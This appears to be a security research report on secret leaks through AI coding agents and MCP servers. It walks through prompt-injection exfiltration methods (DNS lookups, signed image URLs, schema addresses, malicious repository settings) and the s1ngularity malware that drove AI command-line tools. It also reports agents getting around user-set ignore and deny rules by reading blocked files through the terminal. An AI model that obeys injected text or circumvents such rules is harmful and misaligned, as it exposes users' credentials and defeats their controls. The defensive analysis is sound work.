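| What failed | The agent followed the stranger's text with the owner's access | The agent followed the customer's text with a role exempt from row-level rules | The server did not keep customers apart |
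| Evidence | Demonstration | Demonstration | Possible exposure of real data |

The trifecta closely fits the GitHub and Supabase attacks, and removing any one of its parts would have stopped either one. It does not explain the Asana case, because an Asana user could have received another company's data after asking a harmless question, with no hostile text in the context and no tool for publishing anything. A company that used the trifecta as its only test could have approved a read-only connection to Asana and missed the fault.

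"Confused deputy" is a broader term. If Asana's server answered one company's request with another company's data, it used access that the requester did not have, which meets the four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity*. But nobody had to trick the server, so the case falls outside the everyday meaning of the term.

### What the remedies would have stopped

The researchers and vendors proposed different remedies, most of which address only one or two of the cases. In the table, each remedy is assumed to work as intended.

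| Remedy | GitHub | Supabase | Asana | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repository per session | Blocks the step from the public repository to the private ones | Does not apply | No effect | Work across several repositories needs separate sessions |
| Read-only access | Blocks the pull request | Blocks the new message in the ticket | No effect | The agent cannot submit fixes or answer tickets |
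| Narrower token or role | Blocks the attack if the token covers only the public repository | Blocks the attack if the role cannot read the token table | Could reduce the amount of data at risk | The user has to set up access for each kind of task |
| Approval of every action | Works if the user notices the unexpected request | Works if the user notices the unexpected query | No effect | Frequent interruptions |
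| Hiding outsiders' text | Keeps the attacker's issue from the agent | Keeps the ticket from the agent | No effect | The agent cannot handle reports from the public |

#### One repository per session

Invariant Labs published a rule for its Guardrails product that limits an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has used a tool on the Pacman repository, the software blocks any call that names a different one. The rule compares repository names, so it does not depend on detecting hostile text.

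An important advantage of a rule about repository names is that an attacker can't weaken it with more persuasive wording. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch, say, 95% of prompt injections, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

The rule gets in the way of ordinary work. A developer who changes a shared library often has to update the programs that use it, which may be in other repositories. The rule also offers no protection when the secret and the hostile text are in the same place. For example, a private repository may contain text copied from a customer's email. In the Supabase demonstration, the tickets and the tokens were in the same database.

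The software also has to enforce the limit correctly. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's official MCP server for Git. Users could restrict the server to one repository, but before version 2025.12.17 it did not properly check file paths in requests, so a caller could reach content outside that repository.

#### Read-only access

Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode at the time of the demonstration, and Willison credited the company for this. In that mode, the agent could still have read the tokens but could not have written them into the ticket. GitHub's server also has a read-only mode, which Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) presents as an option for people who do not want to grant write access.

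Supabase nevertheless warns that prompt injection remains the main concern in read-only mode. The mode stops the agent from leaking private data by writing it to the database, but the agent still has that data in its context. If it can also open web pages or send messages through a second MCP server, the data can leave that way. Read-only mode therefore protects against theft only if the user has checked every other tool the agent can use.

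An agent that answers questions about a database rarely needs to change it, so removing its write access has little effect on its work. But the user in the GitHub demonstration had asked the agent to address the issues, and without write access it could only have suggested what to do.

#### Narrower tokens

A token restricted to the Pacman repository would have stopped the GitHub attack even if the model had followed every instruction in the issue, because GitHub would have denied access to the private files. Restricting the token is the most dependable remedy for that case because it does not rely on the model, the host or the user's attention.

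Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent's access to the repositories its task needs, but also says that token permissions are often rigid and limit what an agent can do. The firm had an interest in saying so because it offered a more flexible product, but the difficulty is real. A developer with 20 repositories would have to use a broad token or keep switching between narrow ones. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) made its server filter the available tools according to the token's permissions. This hides tools the agent can't use, but a user who supplies a broad token still gives the agent broad access.

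Supabase's project-scoped mode limits the server's queries to a single project, which protects the developer's other projects. It would not have separated the tickets from the tokens, because the agent was allowed to access the database containing both. To keep them apart, the agent would have needed a role that could read only the ticket table. In September 2025, Supabase listed tokens with permissions for particular tools and data among its planned improvements.

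#### Following the data

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends a more ambitious approach called taint tracking, in which software marks sensitive data when the agent reads it and then blocks marked data from tools that send information out. In the GitHub case, this could let the agent read private repositories and create public pull requests without letting it put private content in those requests. Taint tracking is difficult because a model rewrites what it reads. The software must either recognise a salary that the agent has turned into a sentence about the person who earns it, or treat everything the agent writes after reading private data as sensitive.

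Supabase suggests CaMeL, a design in which a quarantined model handles untrusted text and a privileged model controls the actions. Only a developer who builds the whole system can adopt it. Willison points out that such designs do not help people who connect ready-made tools to a ready-made agent, and he advises them to avoid the three-part combination.

#### Keeping customers apart

None of these measures would have fixed the bug in Asana's server, which only Asana could correct. Customers could have connected fewer projects or waited for the beta to mature. UpGuard recommends strict tenant isolation and detailed logs of every request. The logs would at least let a vendor find out afterwards who received which data.

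Asana now keeps tokens for its MCP server separate from those for its ordinary API, so a stolen MCP token gives access to less. In 2025, however, the people who might have seen another company's data did not need a stolen token, because they were logged in to their own accounts.

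## August 2025 to early 2026: coding tools steered into sending secrets out

A coding agent doing ordinary work already meets two conditions of the lethal trifecta, because it can read both the keys in a project and text written by strangers, such as the documentation of a downloaded library. From the summer of 2025, researchers focused on the third condition, a way to send data out, and looked for everyday features of these tools that could send text off the machine without the developer's approval.

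Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, published the largest set of findings in August 2025, about one a day. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts on products including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules and Windsurf. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), one of his aims was to draw attention to vendors that had not responded to his reports. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called the series "fantastic and horrifying" when it was half finished.

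### Commands approved in advance

Claude Code asked permission before running most commands, but to reduce interruptions, Anthropic had put some on an allowlist so they could run without a prompt. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger describes finding this list in the program's code and asking Claude which entries an attacker could misuse. Claude picked out several network diagnostic commands.

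A developer might use such a command to check whether a server is reachable, and it changes nothing on the computer. But the computer must first look up the server's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. That lookup reaches a server chosen by the name's owner, so the owner receives any secret the name contains.

Rehberger put instructions in a source code file. When Claude Code analysed the file, it took a key from the .env file and sent it out in a DNS lookup without asking the user for approval. It had refused earlier instructions that asked openly for the secret or used addresses known from security testing, but it complied once he disguised the request and used an unfamiliar address.

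He reported the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June. An advisory followed in August, after the company had forced old versions to update. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), which reproduces the advisory, rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10. Anthropic attributed the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and noted that an attacker needed a way to get text into the model's context.

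Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent with over a million downloads, had the same weakness. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes how the agent sorted commands into read-only, changing and destructive ones. It counted network diagnostics as read-only and ran them without asking the user. The categories were based on what a command could do to the user's computer, not on whether it could send data to another computer.

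Rehberger reported this flaw on 5 July 2025. On 29 July, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released a version that asks for confirmation. He complained that the company had patched the flaw quietly and seemed unwilling to publish an advisory. AWS published one, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), on 7 October and thanked him in it. AWS wrote that a developer had to accept a manipulated suggestion and that metadata could leak. But in Rehberger's demonstration, the developer only asked for an explanation of a file, and the agent leaked the contents of .env.

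Approving a destination in advance can cause the same problem. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, Claude Code versions before 2.1.163 could fetch any page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face without asking the user, including pages an attacker controlled.

### Cursor's move from a denylist to an allowlist

Users of the code editor Cursor could switch on an auto-run mode, in which the agent ran commands without asking, and write a denylist of commands that still needed their permission. *The Denylist Delusion* (Naamneh and Gold, 2025) reported four ways around the denylist. An agent could encode a blocked command, nest it inside another, put it in a script or spell it differently. These worked because Cursor compared the text of a command with the list, but a shell, the program that runs terminal commands, accepts the same command in many forms.

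Cursor first replied that a more careful user could have blocked the shells and other programs these methods relied on. Naamneh and Gold answered that no blocklist could be complete, because every command can be written in an unlimited number of equivalent ways. They also argued that a control that doesn't work can be worse than none, since users who trust it don't look for other protection. Both work for Backslash, which sells such protection, but their argument about blocklists doesn't depend on Backslash's product.

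Cursor then said it would retire the denylist in version 1.3. That version came out on 29 July 2025 with an allowlist instead, The Hacker News reports. The same article describes a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer in which a developer asked Cursor to download a project and set it up. Hidden text in the project's readme took over the agent, which searched the developer's files for keys and sent them to the attacker.

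An allowlist makes the agent ask the user before running a command that nobody anticipated, which a denylist would let through. An unusual spelling therefore no longer helps the attacker, but the user is interrupted more often.

An allowlist works only if the software correctly identifies what it is about to run. Cursor had already offered one as an option, but according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an attacker could get past it in versions before 1.3 by placing a second command inside an approved one. This affected only users who had changed the default setting, which required them to approve every command. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes a similar bypass, present from version 1.3.4 until Cursor fixed it in 2.0. In Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, an attacker could similarly get data out without a further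 prompt after a user had approved a harmless command. Google fixed this in version 0.1.14 on 25 July 2025.

Claude Code's allowlist had failed for a different reason. The software recognised the command correctly, but the command should not have been on the list.

Cursor later made a sandbox the default. In the forum thread *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a staff member explained that commands inside the sandbox run without prompts and that the boundary is the workspace, the folder open in the editor. The user who started the thread had opened the entire disk as a workspace, and the staff member acknowledged that the boundary then gave little protection. Even a normal workspace often contains an .env file with keys in it, and those keys are safe only if the sandbox also restricts network access.

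### Diagrams and images

An agent can also leak data without running a command, just by displaying an answer. Cursor could draw diagrams from short text descriptions, and Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* shows that a diagram could include an image from an outside server. As in EchoLeak, the image's address carried the stolen data to that server. Rehberger used this to extract an API key (a credential for an online service) from a configuration file and, in a second test, the notes Cursor had saved about its user. The diagram appeared already finished, so the user had no chance to see the data being sent.

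He reported this on 30 June 2025. Cursor resolved it on 7 July and released the fix in version 1.3. A closely related leak still affected versions up to 1.6, and SentinelOne reports that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, fixed it in 1.7.

#### CamoLeak

GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant on the GitHub website, had a defence against leaks through images. GitHub allows browsers to load images only from its own addresses. Projects often need to show images from elsewhere, so GitHub fetches these through an intermediate server called Camo. Every Camo address has a cryptographic signature that only GitHub can create, so an attacker's instructions could not make Copilot invent a working address with private data in it.

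In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found a way to pass hidden instructions to GitHub's Copilot Chat, which he describes in *CamoLeak*. He put the instructions in a pull request's description, using GitHub's feature for hidden comments. Visitors to the page could not see the comment, but it entered Copilot Chat's context when one of them asked about the pull request. Copilot Chat had that visitor's permissions, so it could open the visitor's private repositories.

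Mayraz got the data out by having GitHub sign an image address for each character in advance. Copilot then displayed invisible images in an order that spelled out the private text, and his server recorded the order of the requests. Every address passed GitHub's check because it was genuine. The check prevented any single address from containing stolen data, but the order of the addresses could still reveal it.

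Mayraz extracted the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. In another test, he had Copilot search a user's code for cloud access keys and send him the result. He rated the severity of the Copilot flaw at 9.6 out of 10. To fix it, GitHub had stopped displaying all images in Copilot Chat by 14 August 2025. Mayraz had also shown a simpler version of the attack that required the user to click a link.

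Legit Security published the finding on 8 October. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies it as an incident with realised harm, but Mayraz's account describes only tests, so the evidence amounts to a demonstration.

### Editor features made for people

In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published findings called IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools for checking, running and managing software. The Hacker News reports that Marzouk found over 30 flaws in six months, 24 of which received CVE numbers. The flaws affected tools including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

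Marzouk argues that vendors added agents to existing editors without reconsidering the editors' own features, which they treated as safe because people had used them for years. A feature that is harmless when a person decides what to write in a file can be dangerous when an agent under a stranger's influence decides.

One of his examples exploits the way code editors check structured data files. Such a file can include the web address of a schema, which describes what the file should contain. The editor downloads the schema and uses it to point out mistakes. In the attack, planted text led the agent to read a secret and then write a data file whose schema address contained it. When the editor requested that address, it sent the secret to the attacker's server.

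The agent only read one file and wrote another, which many of these tools allow without asking. The editor made the network request, so a permission prompt for network commands would not have appeared, and a sandbox that covers only terminal commands would not have blocked the request.

A second group of attacks used editor settings that specify which program to run for a routine job, such as checking code for errors. If the agent changed such a setting to point to an attacker's program, the editor ran that program with the user's permissions. This required the agent to write files without approval, which the affected tools allowed by default in the workspace.

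Marzouk's main evidence is that the same few attack patterns worked, in some form, on every AI editor he tested. An assumption shared by all the vendors could explain these results, which are too widespread to come from a coding mistake in one product. However, his tests do not show what the vendors had considered internally, and some may have known about a risk and accepted it. Anthropic, for example, responded to two of the patterns in Claude Code with a security warning. AWS changed Kiro on 1 August 2025 so that it asks before editing certain settings files, but only in its supervised mode.

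He proposes a principle called "Secure for AI", under which developers would examine how an agent could misuse each existing feature. He advises users to open only trusted projects and connect only trusted MCP servers, which is difficult for anyone whose job includes evaluating unfamiliar code. Other researchers reported related flaws at the same time, including one in Google's Antigravity editor that could send credentials out through the agent's browser.

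### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Aim Labs, which had discovered EchoLeak, found that Cursor did not always wait for the user's approval before acting on a configuration change. A message in a public Slack channel could lead Cursor's agent to add a new MCP server to its configuration. Cursor started the server immediately, which ran the attacker's command even if the user then rejected the change. Cursor fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-54135, in version 1.3.

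Claude Code had a similar problem with settings stored in repositories. A team can keep a settings file in its project so that everyone gets the same configuration, but anyone who can change the project's files can also change this one. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security firm Check Point found by testing what such a file could do.

When a user starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar project, a dialog asks whether they trust the project. The first flaw involved hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. After the user accepted the dialog, a hook from the settings file ran without further confirmation, although the dialog had suggested that Claude Code would ask first. The second flaw let a settings file approve the project's own MCP servers, whose start-up commands then ran while the dialog was still on screen.

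The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's API key for Anthropic's service. A setting controls where Claude Code sends its requests. The researchers changed it to watch the traffic and saw several requests leave before they had answered the dialog. Each request included the full key in readable form. An attacker could therefore have published a repository with this setting pointed at their own server and received the key of anyone who started Claude Code in it.

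The program attached the key to its requests automatically, without prompt injection, so a model better at recognising hostile instructions would not have helped.

A thief could use the key to run up charges and to reach files that the key owner's colleagues had stored in the same workspace on Anthropic's platform. The platform did not allow downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers used the key to have Claude make a copy, which they could download.

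Check Point reported the three flaws separately, and Anthropic fixed each before publication:

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks that ran without a separate question | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | A clearer warning in the trust dialog |
| MCP servers that started before consent | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | No server starts before the user approves it |
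| API key sent before consent | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No requests leave before the user accepts the dialog |

Anthropic disclosed the third flaw on 21 January 2026, and Check Point published its account on 25 February. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* gives 2.0.65 as the first safe version. In January, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) listed no known exploitation.

The fixes ensure that the user's answer takes effect, but one answer still covers a whole project. Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend inspecting the configuration folders of AI tools before opening a project and reviewing changes to them as carefully as changes to code. They observe that developers rarely do this because developers see settings as information about a project rather than something that runs.

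Amazon Q had a comparable flaw in 2026. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that a project's configuration could expose a developer's AWS credentials through an MCP server. Amazon responded by requiring approval before any such server starts and limiting the environment variables it receives. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* lists the fix under version 1.69.0 of the plugin's language server.

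### s1ngularity: an attack with real losses

The researchers in these cases were testing products, but actual attackers also targeted developers' tools. In July 2025, someone tried to alter the code of the Amazon Q extension, though Amazon told Fortune (2025) that the attempt affected no customer resources. A month later, an attack on Nx, a widely used tool for building software, exposed thousands of working credentials.

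Developers install Nx from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, about six million times a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, describes how attackers exploited an automated job in the project's GitHub repository and stole the token that Nx used to publish its packages. On 26 August 2025 they released malicious versions of Nx, which stayed available for four hours.

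During installation, the malicious package ran a script that collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. The script then used GitHub's command-line tool to publish them in a new public repository under the victim's account. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attackers chose this method because it didn't require a server that investigators could trace.

The script also looked for the AI command-line tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts switched off and told it to list files that might contain secrets. The malware then tried to publish those files as well. Their program was already running with the user's rights, so the attackers could instruct the agent directly instead of tricking it with hidden text.

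#### How much the AI tools added

The AI tools contributed little to the theft. In a sample of over a thousand victims, Wiz found that the AI search had taken over 20,000 files from 225 users. These files contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. The attack as a whole leaked over 2,000 verified secrets. Ordinary code collected nearly all of them and would have worked on a computer without any AI tool.

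Wiz and GitGuardian (2025), a firm that monitors GitHub for leaked credentials, counted different samples:

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets exposed in the first wave | Over 2,000 verified | 2,349 different secrets, about half still valid |
| Victims with an AI tool installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Success of the AI search | Data taken in under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the file list |
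| Private repositories later made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

GitGuardian attributes many of the failed searches to model refusals, some of which described the request as looking like credential theft. Wiz found several other causes. Some tools had no credit left or no working login. Claude's option for skipping prompts sometimes needed an approval that the user had never given. In many cases, the agent searched only the Nx package's folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

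Refusals stopped almost a quarter of the Claude runs, and a default setting that confined Gemini to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs. Unlike the folder restriction, a refusal depends on how the attacker words the request. The attackers used three wordings during the four hours, one of which made models refuse more often. With more time, they could have tested which wording worked best.

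#### What happened to the stolen credentials

GitHub removed the public repositories, but more than 24 hours later, Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. On 28 August, attackers used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in these repositories, 11,168 of them valid. This second wave makes s1ngularity a confirmed loss, since someone had evidently taken and used the tokens.

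GitHub had cancelled most of the leaked tokens by the evening of 30 August, but about 5% still worked. On 31 August, two compromised accounts published over 500 more repositories, all from one organisation. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations about the leak, and most had not known it affected them. The Nx team had posted warnings in the public repositories where the secrets appeared, but these repositories belonged to individual developers, whose employers did not see the warnings.

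Nx stopped using a stored npm token. The registry now checks that a release comes from the project's own build pipeline, and a team member must approve each release with a second login factor.

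## From October 2025: ignore rules that did not stop agents from reading secrets

The s1ngularity attackers had to get their own program onto a victim's computer before they could misuse its AI tools. From October 2025, users and companies reported agents that read secrets during ordinary work, often from environment files that users thought they had blocked. Most of these cases involved no attacker. The secrets went to the model provider as part of the context and often stayed in session records.

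### One file, several ways to read it

An agent can open the same file with a built-in tool or a terminal command, and a control on one doesn't necessarily cover the other, as the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains.

Ignore files usually cover only the agent's built-in tools. If the agent uses its file tool to open .env, the software finds the path on the ignore list and refuses. But if the agent reads the file with a terminal command, the operating system allows it because the user's account has permission, and doesn't check the ignore list.

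A search through the whole folder can also return the secret, as in the earlier .env example. Programs commonly copy the contents of .env into environment variables when they start, so a command that lists those variables can show the keys even if the file is blocked or missing.

### Cursor's "known limitation"

In October 2025, a user's post on Cursor's forum, *Cursor reads .env even though it is on .cursorignore*, described how the agent had got around Cursor's ignore file, .cursorignore. The user had asked the agent, running Claude Sonnet 4 in auto-run mode, to find a bug. The agent found that a second settings file lacked some variables and looked in .env to check them. The bug was caused by the user's Supabase service being paused and had nothing to do with either file.

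The user had undone the chat, so there is no record of which command the agent ran. But a staff member confirmed that this could happen and called it a known limitation. The ignore file kept .env out of Cursor's index and stopped the AI from accessing it directly, but could not block terminal commands.

The staff member suggested three workarounds: hiding .env through an editor setting, watching the agent's commands and stopping it if necessary, or storing secrets outside the project folder. The editor setting hides the file only in the editor, so terminal commands can still open it. Watching every command defeats the purpose of auto-run mode. Moving the secrets makes the agent less likely to find them, but without a sandbox its commands can still read other folders.

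#### Six models and a login form

In January 2026, another user tested how different models reacted to an ignored file. *Security/Privacy issue* describes how the user added the file containing a website's login form to .cursorignore, then asked for a list of password rules below the password field, a change that required that file.

Five of the six models tried to print the file in the terminal: GPT-5.1 Codex Max, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok Code. Composer 1, Cursor's own model, instead created a separate example file to show how the change would work.

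When the user asked for the protected file directly, the agent refused, saying it was on the ignore list. The agent tried to get around the rule only when the blocked file kept it from finishing another task. Gemini acknowledged that .cursorignore listed the file, then looked for another way to read it. Working around an obstacle is useful when a program is missing, for example, but here the obstacle was a rule the user had set.

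An agent that tried to read the file did not always succeed, because Cursor could still ask for approval unless the user had allowlisted the command. Users have reason to allowlist commands that print files, since these commands change nothing. The test covered one task, and newer models have since replaced the ones it compared, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do this today.

Staff again called the behaviour a known limitation and advised users to keep such commands off the allowlist and confirm every terminal command. But they gave conflicting instructions for making every command need approval. In the January thread, they told users to keep the "Ask Every Time" setting off, while in *cursorignore ignored for command prompt functions* they said to keep it on.

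#### Cursor's rule in 2026

Built-in tools did not always follow the ignore list either. In February 2026, a user of version 2.4.31 reported this in a thread titled *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool* (Grep is a search tool). The user had tried to protect the folder that holds login keys for other computers, and found that even the block on terminal commands worked inconsistently. By June, staff said that the built-in tools, including search, always checked .cursorignore.

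The September 2026 version of Cursor's help page *Ignore files* says that Cursor by default ignores .env files and follows .gitignore, but warns that terminal commands and MCP tools may still be able to read ignored files.

### Claude Code: an ignore file with no effect

Some users list files containing secrets in a .claudeignore file, modelled on other tools' ignore files, but Claude Code does not use it. In January 2026, The Register tested Claude Code 2.1.12 and found that it read secrets despite such ignore rules. The model also wrongly described .claudeignore as a working control. A model can easily make this mistake because it produces a plausible answer without checking the software's code, and many tools have similarly named ignore files.

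Anthropic tells users to move the entries into deny rules. The example settings file in its documentation blocks .env, files whose names begin with ".env." and everything in a folder called "secrets".

#### What deny rules catch

These rules do work, but what they block has changed. In an earlier test, Freitag found that Claude Code left denied files out of folder listings and refused to open them with its reading tool. Claude Code could still print the files through the terminal, though in its default mode at the time it would ask the user first.

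Deny rules now cover recognised terminal commands too, so the simplest form of Freitag's test should fail. According to Anthropic's current documentation, they also cover shortcuts to a blocked file under another name, and text that a connected editor shares automatically when the file is open.

Anthropic warns, however, that a rule against a particular command blocks it as Claude usually writes it, but is not a security boundary that prevents the program from being run in other ways. Naamneh and Gold had made the same point about Cursor's denylist.

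In *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, the developer jankovd describes using several overlapping deny rules to block a folder containing credentials for deploying a website. Claude Code still produced output that included a secret, preceded by a file name and line number, as in search results. This fits one of the remaining documented gaps, which involves searches that never name the file. jankovd replaced the secret and blamed the rules for applying only to the reading tool rather than to the file itself.

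#### Rules that protect the wrong thing

Users can also write a deny rule that looks correct but protects nothing. Claude Code accepts a rule that bars its search tool from a named folder but does not apply it, so the user has to write a rule against reading the folder instead. In a user's personal settings, a path that starts with a single slash refers to Claude Code's own settings folder, so a rule meant to protect a project's "secrets" folder may point to a folder that does not exist.

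A type of add-on that Anthropic calls a mod can also approve an action that a deny rule has refused, if the computer has neither company-managed settings nor a business login. A company can prevent this by managing the settings centrally, and its employees cannot override a deny rule set that way.

Claude Code still did comparatively well in the aiignore-cli project's test of seven coding tools. *Most AI Coding Tools Fail Basic File Exclusion Tests, Report Finds* reports that only its rules blocked both the built-in reading tool and ordinary terminal commands. In GitHub Copilot, only an organisation's administrators could exclude files, and the exclusions did not apply when Copilot worked as an agent. The article is a second-hand summary, and these products change quickly, so it is weak evidence about current versions.

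### A written instruction and the fear of training

In a case from April 2026, a developer using Claude through Cursor told the agent not to read .env. He put this rule in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, rather than in an ignore file. The agent read .env anyway, because no software enforces such an instruction.

A colleague of his worried that the provider could use the file to train a model, and that a stranger might later get the key out of that model. Whether the provider may train on the file depends on the account. Anthropic's data terms allow it for consumers who have agreed, and a developer who uses Claude through Cursor also has to check Cursor's terms. The worry about a stranger getting the key is speculative, as there was no evidence that a model had later revealed it.

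Keeping only test keys on a developer's computer would be safer, but some smaller online services have no test version, so developers end up with live keys in their project folders. As a partial solution, some password managers present a virtual .env file that is never stored on disk and ask the user to approve each request to open it. The user can then let a test program read the keys but refuse when the agent is only looking through the folder. The user still has to work out which program is trying to open the file, and a test program that prints a key in an error message would still put it in the agent's context.

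### Google Antigravity: the same gap under attack

An attacker can exploit the same gap, as PromptArmor demonstrated in November 2025 with Gemini running in Antigravity, Google's code editor with built-in agents. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a setting that lets the agent open files listed in .gitignore. The setting was off by default, so a developer who had listed .env in .gitignore could reasonably expect the agent not to open it.

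In the demonstration, the user asked Gemini to add a feature to an application and gave it a link to an online guide, which contained instructions in tiny print. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) quotes a condensed version of these instructions, which presented the credential theft as a way to use a tool for visualising code. When the file tool refused to open .env, Gemini printed the file with a terminal command and sent the credentials out through Antigravity's built-in browser.

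The attacker's text instructed Gemini to collect credentials, but PromptArmor reports that Gemini switched to the terminal on its own after the refusal. The models in the login form test had behaved similarly without an attacker.

Other default settings also helped the attack succeed. PromptArmor used the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when a person needs to review its plans or commands. Antigravity limited its browser to a list of allowed websites, but the default list included a service where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. The attack required the browser feature to be on, though PromptArmor said it had found three other ways to get data out without it.

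Google warned new users about data theft. PromptArmor considered it extremely implausible that users would check every action, since Antigravity encourages them to run several agents in the background. PromptArmor published the flaw without first reporting it privately because Google had already acknowledged this kind of risk. The evidence is a demonstration by a company that sells protection against such attacks, but the demonstration used Google's recommended settings.

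### NordLayer: ten sessions and a missing file

In the earlier cases, someone had tried to keep the agent away from the secrets, but in the case that the security company NordLayer described in November 2026, the project's own instructions led the agent to them. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* reports that a quality assurance engineer had asked a coding agent to review proposed software changes. The agent needed an access token for GitLab, a service that hosts code, and the project's instructions were to look for the token in an environment file.

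The agent needed only the GitLab token, but the same file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the agent read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

The agent then worked in a fresh copy of the project that did not contain the file. It printed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords and credentials. It later acknowledged that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended replacing them.

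A rule against reading the file would have stopped the agent from getting the GitLab token, so the engineer would probably have had to remove the rule or supply the token another way. Nor would the rule have stopped the agent from printing the environment variables. A separate file with only the GitLab token would have kept the other credentials out of the first ten sessions. Better still, a small program could have used the token to contact GitLab and returned only the proposed changes, keeping the token out of the model's context.

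NordLayer sells AI Scout, the monitoring product that observed the session, and did not name the company involved. The account describes secrets reaching an AI provider but gives no evidence that an outsider obtained them. The agent admitted its mistake after the secrets had already reached the provider.

#### A second route to Confluence

In NordLayer's other case, an employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

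TechRadar describes this as an agent getting around company restrictions, but the employee suggested the workaround. The restriction applied to one connection, not to the pages themselves. To keep certain pages away from AI tools, a company would have to restrict access in Confluence, for instance by controlling who can create tokens and what those tokens can open.

Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer told TechRadar that "security controls only ever cover the cases someone foresaw". He also said that agents do not know a company's rules because nobody has trained them as employees, and that they forget rules between sessions. TechRadar recommends keeping valuable passwords in secure vaults and giving employees approved ways to reach the data they need.

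### What a sandbox changes

A sandbox can stop terminal commands from reading files that the file tool is blocked from reading, because its limits apply however the agent words a command. *Sandboxing*, a page in the documentation for Zed, another code editor, gives complicated scripts as an example of where permission rules are of limited use.

*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, a post by Haugland and two colleagues at Cursor (2026), describes how Cursor builds its sandbox rules partly from .cursorignore. On macOS, the system checks each attempt to open a file against these rules. The rules also prevent commands from changing .cursorignore, since an agent could otherwise remove a file from the list and then read it. On Linux, Cursor covers ignored files with copies that commands can't read or change.

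Haugland reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, mostly because they no longer needed approval for each command. In February 2026, about a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox.

#### A condition few users knew about

The forum thread *Documentation feedback* shows how hard it was to find out what .cursorignore did. In June 2026, a user evaluating Cursor for a company noticed that the sandbox blocked ignored files, although the documentation still said that terminal commands could read them. A staff member explained that the ignore list applied to commands inside the sandbox but not to commands outside it, and proposed adding this to the documentation.

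The user then reported an exception in *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*. In a project that did not use Git, a command inside the sandbox could read an ignored file. Staff confirmed that this was intentional. Without Git to mark the limits of a project, Cursor might have to search an entire home folder for files to block, which could take a long time. The documentation did not mention this exception.

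#### Claude Code's way out of the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox also enforces the user's deny rules, but Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes an exception. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude can retry it outside the sandbox after the normal permission checks. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but the protection may then depend on a user reading another prompt. An administrator can turn the exception off.

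Blocking a file also doesn't protect environment variables. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit them by default, including any credentials they contain. One setting removes credentials for Anthropic and cloud providers, but it might not remove a token for a human resources system, like the one in the NordLayer case. Outside the sandbox, Claude Code in manual mode asks before running a process listing that could print environment variables.

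#### When the block is too broad

Antigravity's later terminal sandbox did enforce .gitignore, but this also blocked files that were not secret. Developers list many files there because they are large or easy to recreate. A Mac user complained in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)* that the sandbox blocked the folders that hold a project's installed packages, so ordinary programs stopped working.

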